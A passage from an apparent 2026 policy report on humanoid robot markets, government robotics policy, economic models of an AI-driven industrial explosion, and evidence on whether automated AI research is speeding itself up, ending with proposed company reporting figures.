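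Forecasts of actual sales are lower. The market research company IDC expects humanoid shipments to exceed 750,000 in 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* ("IDC: nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in first half"). Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. Much of the difference probably comes from the surge in demand that Denain and Rivière assume. They leave out AI managing the expansion and robots helping to build more robots, either of which could speed it up.

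### Teaching robots and certifying them

Robots learn physical tasks largely from recordings of people doing them, and few recordings exist. At a training centre in Liuzhou with more than 100 humanoids, a dozen trainers in headsets steer some of them through jobs such as sorting crates and packing noodles. A novice gets one usable movement in about 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer one in 50. If each attempt took a minute, 10,000 usable movements would take novices 50,000 hours and experienced trainers about 8,300. Training the trainers well is therefore worth far more than buying them extra robots.

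The centre plans to sell its data to factories, but three employees told Reuters that it has no clear path to profit. In June the Chinese government told 10 provinces to name at least 20 sites each for training robots in real workplaces. These sites need a common standard for good data. Without one, a Chinese industry newspaper has warned, local centres may duplicate each other's work and produce poor recordings, according to VietTimes' *Robot hình người Trung Quốc bị nghi “thổi phồng” doanh thu* ("Chinese humanoid robots suspected of inflated revenue"). The recordings also need variety, because robots still struggle when the lighting, camera angle or tools change. One test of a centre's usefulness is whether its recordings help a robot in a factory that the trainers have never visited.

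Safety rules also take time to develop. A conventional industrial arm usually works behind a fence and stops when someone opens the gate. A two-legged robot can't always stop safely this way, because it may fall over when it loses power. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was developed around arms, and standards bodies have only recently started on rules for robots that have to balance.

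To certify a robot for use near people, a maker has to list the ways it could hurt someone, measure how hard it hits or grips, and test what happens when a sensor, battery or network connection fails. A regulator also has to decide which software updates require new tests, since an update can change how the robot moves. The regulator can develop these tests on a small number of robots while companies are still building factories. Until the rules exist, robots can work behind fences or on night shifts when nobody is there, and records from that work can later support an application to work alongside people.

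### What governments are doing in 2026

China supports its robot industry at every stage, from research to sales. Its Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to direct AI research towards physical uses and make robots a main driver of growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Beijing's E-Town district offers robot companies sales subsidies, free workspace, computing and vouchers for data. Reuters found that Chinese public bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. State Grid, the national power company, plans to spend another $1 billion on humanoids and other robots.

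Most of the measurable results are in conventional robots. China's robot density rose by 147 per 10,000 workers between 2020 and 2025, compared with about 35 in the EU and 24 in North America. Jane Heffner, the IFR's president, credits a national robot strategy that began ten years ago. Labour shortages and growing car and electronics industries also contributed, so it is not known how much of the increase came from policy. Chinese brands' share of the home market fell from 57% to 55% in 2025 because sales of foreign robots grew faster.

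The United States has relied on restricting imports. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and quadrupeds, as Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains. The rule also covers robots that American firms make abroad. Older models can stay on sale, and companies can apply to the Department of War for an exemption, which is easier to get if they commit to manufacturing in the United States.

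On 28 October President Trump declared imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts a threat to national security. He ordered trade talks but imposed no tariffs, and officials have until about 26 April 2027 to report. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department found the country makes fewer of these goods than it consumes and leaves some of its capacity unused. The proclamation mentions a possible programme of investment incentives, which would address that problem more directly than tariffs. American robot installations rose 12% in 2025, before any of these measures.

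The import rule hurts American companies by cutting off their access to new versions of the cheapest robots to learn on. Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technology spreads in China, calls the ban counterproductive in *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (2026).

South Korea, Japan and the EU have concentrated more on research. The South Korean government set up an alliance of universities and companies in 2025 to develop humanoids, Japan is backing domestic AI models for controlling machines, and the European Commission included robotics in its 2025 strategy for using AI in industry. None of these programmes has yet produced a clear increase in robot use. EU installations fell 11% in 2025 (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*), and Japan's fell even more. Installations depend heavily on when carmakers build new plants. In South Korea, for example, the IFR expects car-industry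 investments to take effect in 2027 and 2028.

### Overcapacity and imported parts

China may already have more humanoid factories than it can use. Lingyi iTech plans to expand its Beijing plant from 10,000 robots a year to 500,000 by 2030, enough to supply two-thirds of the world market that IDC forecasts for that year. More than 150 Chinese companies make humanoids, and the government's planning agency has warned that they are crowding into the market before the technology is ready. Li (*China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, 2026) thinks the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify production on this scale.

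Some economists see this waste as part of China's method. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Reuters that subsidised competition speeds up learning and usually leaves a few strong companies. This approach worked for electric cars and solar panels, but those were mature products when China expanded production. Buyers can also choose industrial arms, which cost roughly as much as humanoids (about $30,000 at current average prices) and are faster and more reliable at repetitive work.

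Sales figures can hide the problem because many buyers want robots for show. *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes a livestreamer in Hangzhou who bought a humanoid for $30,000 and rents it out for exhibitions and marriage proposals at about $443 a day. At that rate it pays for itself after 68 days of rental, but he still calls today's humanoids "basically oversized toys". Most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from robots that serve or entertain visitors in places like theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still running trials.

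Public money can also create sales that don't lead to lasting demand. State-owned companies paid 74% of the value of 30 humanoid robot contracts that the Chinese news site The Paper examined. VietTimes reports that in some cities, a local government and a robot maker jointly fund a data centre, which then buys its robots from the same maker.

Beyond sales totals, officials can check how many hours a week each robot works, how often a person has to step in, and whether private companies order more without a subsidy. Until these results are good, a government can secure reducers, record data and write safety tests, and put off the assembly lines. Keeping a list of car plants that companies can convert in 6 to 10 months costs little.

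A country can also build robot factories and then be unable to get parts. Chinese companies shipped 77.9% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Chinese suppliers are also taking business from the Japanese companies that have long made precision reducers, a type of gearbox. A Western factory that assembles robots from Chinese gearboxes would stop if China restricted exports. An early warning sign is that all the suppliers on the parts list, and their own suppliers, are in the same country.

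A plant that makes 100,000 humanoids a year would need a stockpile of about 150,000 planetary, 100,000 cycloidal and 300,000 strain wave gearboxes to keep running for three months without deliveries. Finding a second supplier takes longer than that, because the robot maker has to test the new gearboxes for wear and may have to redesign the joints around them. It is therefore worth buying a tenth or a fifth of the parts from a more expensive supplier in another country from the start, so that this supplier already has an approved product and can expand.

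## Shifting investment to machinery, metals and power

A factory that makes robot gearboxes needs steel, grinding machines and electricity. Making the grinding machines also takes steel, gearboxes and electricity, so a country that wants many more robots has to expand all these industries together. They are a small part of a rich country's economy, because most people work in services such as shops, offices and hospitals, which aren't equipped to make machinery.

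In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) of Coefficient Giving measured how far the United States is from an economy that could double quickly. He used government input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. He assumed that robots and AI do all the work, industries keep their present production methods, and the economy reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix of industries that grows fastest under such conditions.

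| Sector | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing mix | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4-fold |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16-fold |
| Primary metals, such as raw steel | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11-fold |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6-fold |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6-fold |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3-fold |

These six sectors produce about 10% of US output now and would produce 62% in the fastest-growing mix. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. The shares are only a rough guide because they use current prices, which would change a great deal.

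An economy with that mix could double in a little over a year. The United States can't start with that mix, because machinery would have to grow 16-fold relative to everything else. That is four doublings, so it would take two years even if machinery makers doubled their capacity every six months. To do that, they would have to keep many of the machines they build, so steel mills and power companies would have to wait for theirs.

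### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It divides the explosion into three stages: human labour directed by AI, autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

In the first stage, AI systems use cameras and microphones to watch people work, advise them in real time and plan whole factories. Forethought estimates that physical output could grow about tenfold, based on three factors multiplied together. The first is a factor of 2 for more productive workers, which comes from studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second is a factor of 3 for better-run firms, which comes from a comparison of top firms with average ones. The third is a factor of 2 for office workers who move to manual jobs, which is a guess. The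 forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* puts the gain "within a few years".

Tenfold is probably too high. According to US statistics cited later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a factory near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average one. Binder attributes about a third of the gap between good and bad factories to things AI could fix, such as poor management. That would make the factor for firms about 1.2 instead of 3, and the total about 5. Even a fivefold increase would need far more steel and electricity, which advice to workers can't supply. Forethought's estimate is therefore better evidence of how much more work people could do than of how much more a country could make.

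The second stage starts when robots can do all physical work, including making robots. Forethought thinks the number of robots could then double in about a year, and it reached that estimate in two ways. One compares the value factories add with the cost of their buildings and equipment. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (Forethought's note misprints both as billions). At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in number in about two years. Forethought expects very capable AI to make them two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

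The other method was to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthened this to one or two years, because new factories cost more than rented space and hurried construction costs extra. It then halved the result, assuming AI would do the design and management that robot makers now pay people to do.

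Both estimates reach a one-year doubling time only by assuming large gains from better management. Without those gains, the factory comparison gives two years, about how long solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have taken to double. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought calls its paper a rough research note and has limited confidence in the numbers.

The pace should then pick up as robots get cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three take 18 months in total, the three after that take nine months, and so on. If energy and materials never ran short, all later doublings would happen within six years of the start.

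In the third stage, microscopic machines do the building, and the number of machines doubles in days or weeks. The evidence for this speed is an analogy with animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that bacteria double even faster but can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. A government has little reason to plan for this stage now.

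### How long the first doubling takes

Binder's simplest model has two parts: today's economy, which stays the same size, and a new sector in which robots build more robots and factories. Each year, today's economy gives the new sector a share s of its output, Y. The new sector also reinvests everything it makes, which on its own would make it grow at a rate g. Its capital K (factories, machines and robots) therefore changes at the rate

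dK/dt = gK + sY.

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as today's economy. If v is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, that takes capital of vY. Setting K(t) equal to vY gives the time to the first doubling:

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s).

US private investment is about 18% of GDP, and 13% of GDP goes into physical capital such as buildings and equipment, so 13% is a rough upper limit for s. Reasonable values for the other two are v = 3 and g = 0.6 a year, which on its own means doubling every 1.2 years. These give gv/s = 13.8 and T = 4.5 years. If the new sector gets only 0.1% of output, T is 12.5 years. For these two cases, Binder reports about five and about twelve years.

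| Share of output invested (s) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 8.0 years |

At g = 0.6, cutting investment by a factor of 130 less than triples the wait, because the sector soon grows mostly by reinvesting its own output. Even modest investment can therefore start an industrial explosion, provided g is about 0.6. If g is half that, the wait is about 50 to 80% longer.

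The formula uses v = 3, the ratio of capital to annual output across today's whole economy, including capital-heavy things such as housing. This value makes the estimated doubling time too long. A sector that grows by 0.6 a year through reinvestment must produce at least $0.60 a year for each dollar of capital, so its ratio is at most 1.7. With a ratio of 1.7, the first doubling takes 3.6 years at a 13% share and 11.5 years at 0.1%.

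Investment in AI is already well above the bottom row of the table. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and should spend about twice that in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The 2026 figure is roughly 2.5% of US GDP, which would give a first doubling in about seven years if all of it went into a self-reproducing sector. But most of it buys data centres, which can't make steel or machine tools.

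### Why electricity is the slowest

The simple model assumes that money can turn into any machine immediately. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarises a more realistic version that tracks 71 US industries. In it, an imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much to add. No industry can produce more than its existing plant allows. The planner can invest only what is left after industries have supplied one another, replaced worn-out equipment and kept people's consumption at today's level.

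Machinery and metals double within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, are the slowest to double of the industries that matter for growth. Power is already a large industry, so other industries have less output to spare for expanding it, and it needs a lot of equipment per unit of output. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

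| Utilities output | Free labour | Robots and chips at estimated cost | The same, with plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The first doubling is slow because the economy is still building up its machinery and metal industries. The second takes only 1.4 to 1.9 years. The cost of robots and chips hardly matters, since even free labour would bring the first doubling forward by only about two months. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker day and night would pay for itself in six weeks. But high earnings don't speed up the production of machine tools when the factories that make them are already at full capacity.

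Doubling in 4.3 years means growing by about 17% a year. China's electricity output grew by about 12% a year in the 2000s, one of the fastest expansions in history, and doubled in about six years. In the model, the United States expands faster than that from the first day, with robots doing the work that construction workers did in China.

Running plants around the clock saves the most time, almost two years on the first doubling. Construction delays cancel most of that gain. A company buys materials throughout construction, so the average delay between spending a dollar and getting output from it is about half the building time. With average delays of 0.3 to 0.5 years, the first doubling takes about 4 years instead of 2.4.

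The savings rate, the share of output that a country invests instead of consuming, matters too. If people consume no more than they do today, the savings rate has to pass 60% by the second year and approach 90% by the fourth. No government is likely to manage that in peacetime. China's rate is unusually high for a big economy, at a little over 40%. Binder therefore also tried fixed savings rates, with plants still running around the clock and consumption never falling below today's level.

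| Savings rate | First doubling, no delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay | Second doubling reached, half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.5 years |

Raising the savings rate above about 70% doesn't help, because machinery makers and builders can't expand any faster. At a 20% savings rate, close to the 18% of GDP that US businesses and households invest now, the first doubling takes just under six years even with no construction delays. A country that saves at an ordinary rate should therefore expect the first doubling to take longer than the four years in Binder's summary.

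The country could also try to reuse existing assets. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, and Binder's model allows some of them to be demolished for parts. Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, this brought the first doubling forward by only a few months. Most of those assets are in use, and the largest surplus is in housing, which is of little use for building factories. However, the model doesn't include the queue for grid connections, so it misses the main benefit of reusing old power plants.

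### Testing the assumptions

Binder's timeline starts when AI and robots can do every job, but he doesn't predict when that will be. If they can do only some jobs, growth could be much slower. Jones and Tonetti, economists who studied past automation, estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed. Better machines alone gave little benefit because the tasks people still did limited productivity growth.

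Binder replies that workers whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This holds only if the workers can do the remaining task. If that task is connecting high-voltage equipment, a former cashier needs several years of training, about as long as the first doubling takes. The first doubling could also be faster than in the model if the economy had already shifted towards robots and machinery before full automation.

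A perfect planner knows that automation has arrived and that demand will last. Real companies know neither, and suppliers to the chip industry have already held back expansion because they doubted demand. Binder expects enormous profits to draw in investors, who would bid up machinery prices and construction wages. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, and more people might work in factories. A government would then have to explain to voters why houses and cars cost more during a boom.

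Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that demand could keep up, and one asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, so output could double at least three times before reaching that level. Whether people in poor countries could pay for the extra goods is a separate problem.

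**Fixed techniques.** Binder's later work drops the assumption that industries keep their present methods. Companies with no human workers could do without offices and use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They could also bring back older methods that used more labour and fewer machines, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. With these changes he estimates that an economy already in the right mix could double every four to eight months. That wouldn't speed up the first doubling by as much, because construction delays matter more when growth is fast. If output takes L years to become working capital, an economy that would otherwise grow at a rate a grows at the rate g that solves

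g = a × e^(−gL).

With a half-year construction delay, doubling factory efficiency (a) from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth (g) only from about 0.60 to 0.98, or about 65%. Shorter construction times are therefore more valuable when factories are more efficient.

Mining is only about 1% of output, so higher mining costs wouldn't slow growth much. But building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning it would badly damage the climate. Switching to electricity from solar panels with four hours of battery storage would cut the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 a year. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours isn't enough storage for a reliable supply, so the real maximum could be lower. Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, concludes that only a manufactured energy source such as solar panels can sustain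 growth in the long run. Either the panels must return enough energy to justify making them, or robots must build them.

For the faster economy in his later work, Binder excludes all regulatory time. He also excludes order backlogs, such as those for turbines and transformers, because they reflect how many customers are waiting rather than how long the equipment takes to build. These exclusions are reasonable for an economy that has been growing fast for years, but too optimistic for the first doubling, when new projects would join the existing queues for transformers and grid connections.

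The broad categories also hide shortages. Binder groups advanced chips with other electronics in one of his 71 industries, so his planner can overcome a shortage of chip-making machines by expanding electronics as a whole. A reader objected that advanced chips might hold back growth, because the industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder thought this unlikely, since chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, but accepted that the broad category could be hiding the problem. ASML's trouble in expanding its supply of lithography machines supports the reader's objection, at least for the first few years.

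### What critics dispute

Most economists who have studied full automation accept that it would greatly speed up growth. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic models and found that this result holds across many of them. Automating research as well would add to the acceleration, but automating research alone might not cause it.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year. They advise against high confidence that AI would cause it, partly because the prediction relies on economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises forecasts that rely on the AK model, in which output always rises in proportion to capital. In Binder's method, too, twice as many steel mills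 always make twice as much steel. His detailed tables make it harder to overlook a shortage of machine tools, but they aren't evidence that the proportions would hold in an economy eight times the size.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, rightly remarked that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is. Binder argues that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and that regulation couldn't stop it everywhere because some country would always allow it. Neither argument helps a government estimate when the explosion would happen. Binder's calculations are more useful for deciding which industries to expand, because the order in which industries run short depends less on the date than on how much equipment each one needs.

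### What to expand beforehand

A country that already has spare capacity in the right industries when automation arrives gets a head start. If that capacity is worth K₀ years of today's output, the formula for the first doubling becomes

T = (1/g) ln[(v + s/g) ÷ (K₀ + s/g)].

With v = 3 and g = 0.6, spare capacity worth 10% of a year's output (about $3 trillion for the United States) brings the first doubling forward by about 8 months if the country invests 13% of its output in the new sector, and by more than three years if it invests only 1%. Preparation is therefore most valuable where investors are likely to react slowly. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would pay for the spare capacity, ignoring wear and growth.

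The $3 trillion has to be in equipment that growth would use, and electricity should come first. In an economy that runs on solar power, building enough panels to replace the energy and equipment that went into them takes about 1.6 years, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The equivalent time for machine-tool makers is about a month. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. A country therefore needs to invest in machine tools as well as power stations to get the full benefit.

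Power is also the safest investment if takeoff never comes, because ordinary customers would still use the electricity. Spare factories for transformers and switchgear come next, because grid companies would still use their products. Machine tools are riskier, although ordinary manufacturers buy them too. The case for public money is weakest for steel, because the world already has more steelmaking capacity than it uses. Keeping a closed mill in working order is cheaper than building a new one.

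Imports can fill some gaps, and a small country has no reason to make every kind of machine. But every country may want the same machines at the same time. Binder's model keeps US trade at its present level, so it can't be used to estimate how much a country could import during a boom. A government should look most carefully at products that only a few countries make, such as large transformers, precision bearings and advanced machine tools.

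Officials can find bottlenecks by asking manufacturers of each important product how much they make now, how much they could make with the same equipment on three shifts, and how long doubling that capacity would take. Companies tend to overstate what they could make on three shifts, so it is better to have a few of them run three shifts for a month. The trial also shows which spare parts, maintenance crews or suppliers limit output first. If a transformer factory can double its output only after its steel supplier builds a new rolling line, the ministry should start with the rolling line.

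## Automating AI research and keeping watch over it

Steel mills and power stations take years to double their output, while AI software can improve several times a year. A takeoff driven by automated AI research would also happen inside a few companies, so governments might learn of it only when the results went on sale.

### When progress pays for itself

If AI systems can do everything that AI researchers do, each improvement in their software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. But each improvement also usually makes the next one harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever put into the software doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

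Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the growth of software quality A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

E is the amount of research, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to the software level A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

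In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three branches of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. A doubling takes about 4.5 months at the recent pace, so the following ones would take 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

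The result depends heavily on r. With the same β, a tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years if r were 1.2 and about nine months if r were 1.9. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before, and nine doublings would take more than six years.

Nobody knows r well enough to choose between these cases. The 90% ranges around two of the three estimates extend below 1, in one case to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort from the number of people who had published in a field, which is a rough measure. Compute also grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training, which would make them too low.

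The 17-month figure has two further problems. It may be too long because it starts from today's pace, while full automation would suddenly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current systems. Leading companies now employ thousands. The figure may also be too short, because the ninth doubling would take about two weeks and training a new model takes about three months. Progress could be that fast only if most of it came from improving existing models or from much shorter training runs.

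### Whether chips would limit it

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. If a company gets a million AI researchers and no additional chips, most of the researchers might have nothing to test their ideas on. How much that matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research work and computing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83, so an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If σ were 0, extra researchers would add nothing.

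*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. When salaries rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute will do so. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers replace each other easily.

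Whitfill and Wu then measured compute in experiments close in size to the companies' largest models, instead of in calculations. The price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries because the models grew so much, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still didn't shift their spending towards people. On this measure σ, which describes how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, was −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers are of little use without more large experiments.

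The two results differ on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If researchers can learn what they need from small tests, better software lets them run more tests on the same chips. If they have to test ideas at nearly full size, better software doesn't help, because the company uses it to train a larger model and then needs larger tests. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, as Chan and colleagues point out, but nobody knows how well that will work for future models.

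The data can't settle the matter, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they applied one ratio to every company and year, based on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. This assumption weakens the second result most, because it fixes the number of large experiments that a company could run, which is one of the two inputs the model compares.

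An October 2026 experiment shows that better judgement can save some computing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming, so only the choice of experiments differed. Everyone had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing than the best human attempt on each task to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

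This multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so AI is reaching expert-level results with much less computing. The models' final scores after 40 hours did not improve any faster than before. Relative to the experts, they doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The tasks were also easy to check and gave quick feedback. Since everything ran on one chip, the test couldn't show whether small experiments predict what happens in the largest models.

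### More copies, better models and harder tasks

The calculations with r treat having more AI researchers as equivalent to having better ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per chip on those tasks.

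Research speeds itself up only if the returns to capability and to efficiency are both above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do hold up the research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips across more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

When he drew values at random from these ranges, 49% of the simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress did, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. His model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so 49% is too high as an overall probability if either need is a serious constraint. The more useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than everything else combined.

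*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that even if AI research did take off, AI might improve mainly at the things AI companies can measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Reed thinks AI systems get good at what they practise, and that companies have no records of people doing most jobs. The internet is full of finished code, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

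Reed argues that simulated practice doesn't solve the problem, because an AI system in a data centre can't tell whether it is improving at a task whose results depend on customers, voters or soldiers at the front. Even in programming, software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that passed one well-known automatic test. Reed adds that researchers would still need real problems to find out which learning method works, even if AI could learn how to learn quickly and pick up each job once it started.

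Reed's argument is plausible, though he warns that some of his claims are flippant. Epoch AI found some support for it in November 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's work. According to its *Our latest work*, none met the standard it sets for employees, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index. If Reed is right, countries with good records of industrial or medical work have something AI companies need, even without a leading AI laboratory.

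### How much research has already sped up

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace is the best evidence of a speed-up so far, but progress can double in pace without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier case, in April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began growing 90% faster. Around then, developers were turning to models that reason step by step and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

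Public data also lag behind the models companies have internally. In August 2026 IFP, the Washington think tank, found no recent speed-up in Epoch AI's index, although Anthropic's own data showed one. The blogger thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November, above the earlier trend, but one model is too few to establish a new trend.

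Counting code is even less reliable. METR (2026) describes two cases that would each explain why Anthropic's researchers now produce eight times as much code. If coding is a poor substitute for other research work, AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast. Researchers would then spend no more than about a third as long on it, use the spare time for other work and get 2.75 times as much done overall. If coding is a good substitute, researchers spend almost twice as long on it and produce about four times as much code per hour.

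In October, AI agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough estimate that the feedback from AI progress to AI research can sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index makes that research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, each point has added about 9%. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with fourfold at 15%. They therefore think the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining, but they also see signs that the return is rising.

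### What companies would have to report

The gap between 9% and 15% could close within a few model generations or never, and the companies hold most of the information a government would need to tell which is happening. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that the companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous and that governments should have the option of slowing it. IFP examined the letter in August and found good evidence of rapid automation, but much less evidence of how far it would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. It still recommended preparing, mainly with measures that would be worthwhile even if full automation never came.

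The figures in this table would help most with the disputes over r and compute. Either IFP or Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for each one except the third.

| Figure to report | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| How fast the compute needed for a given result is falling | Is efficiency improving fast enough for research to speed itself up? |
| Research spending on people, experiments and AI agents | Can AI researchers replace experiments? |
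| Size of useful experiments relative to the largest training run | Do experiments have to grow with the models? |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How strong is the feedback now? |
| Test scores of unreleased models | How far do public figures lag behind? |

IFP would let companies decide whether to publish such figures. It wants laws only on companies' risk management plans, serious incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how companies want their models to behave. But OpenAI says governments should require companies to report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to report to governments and independent auditors.

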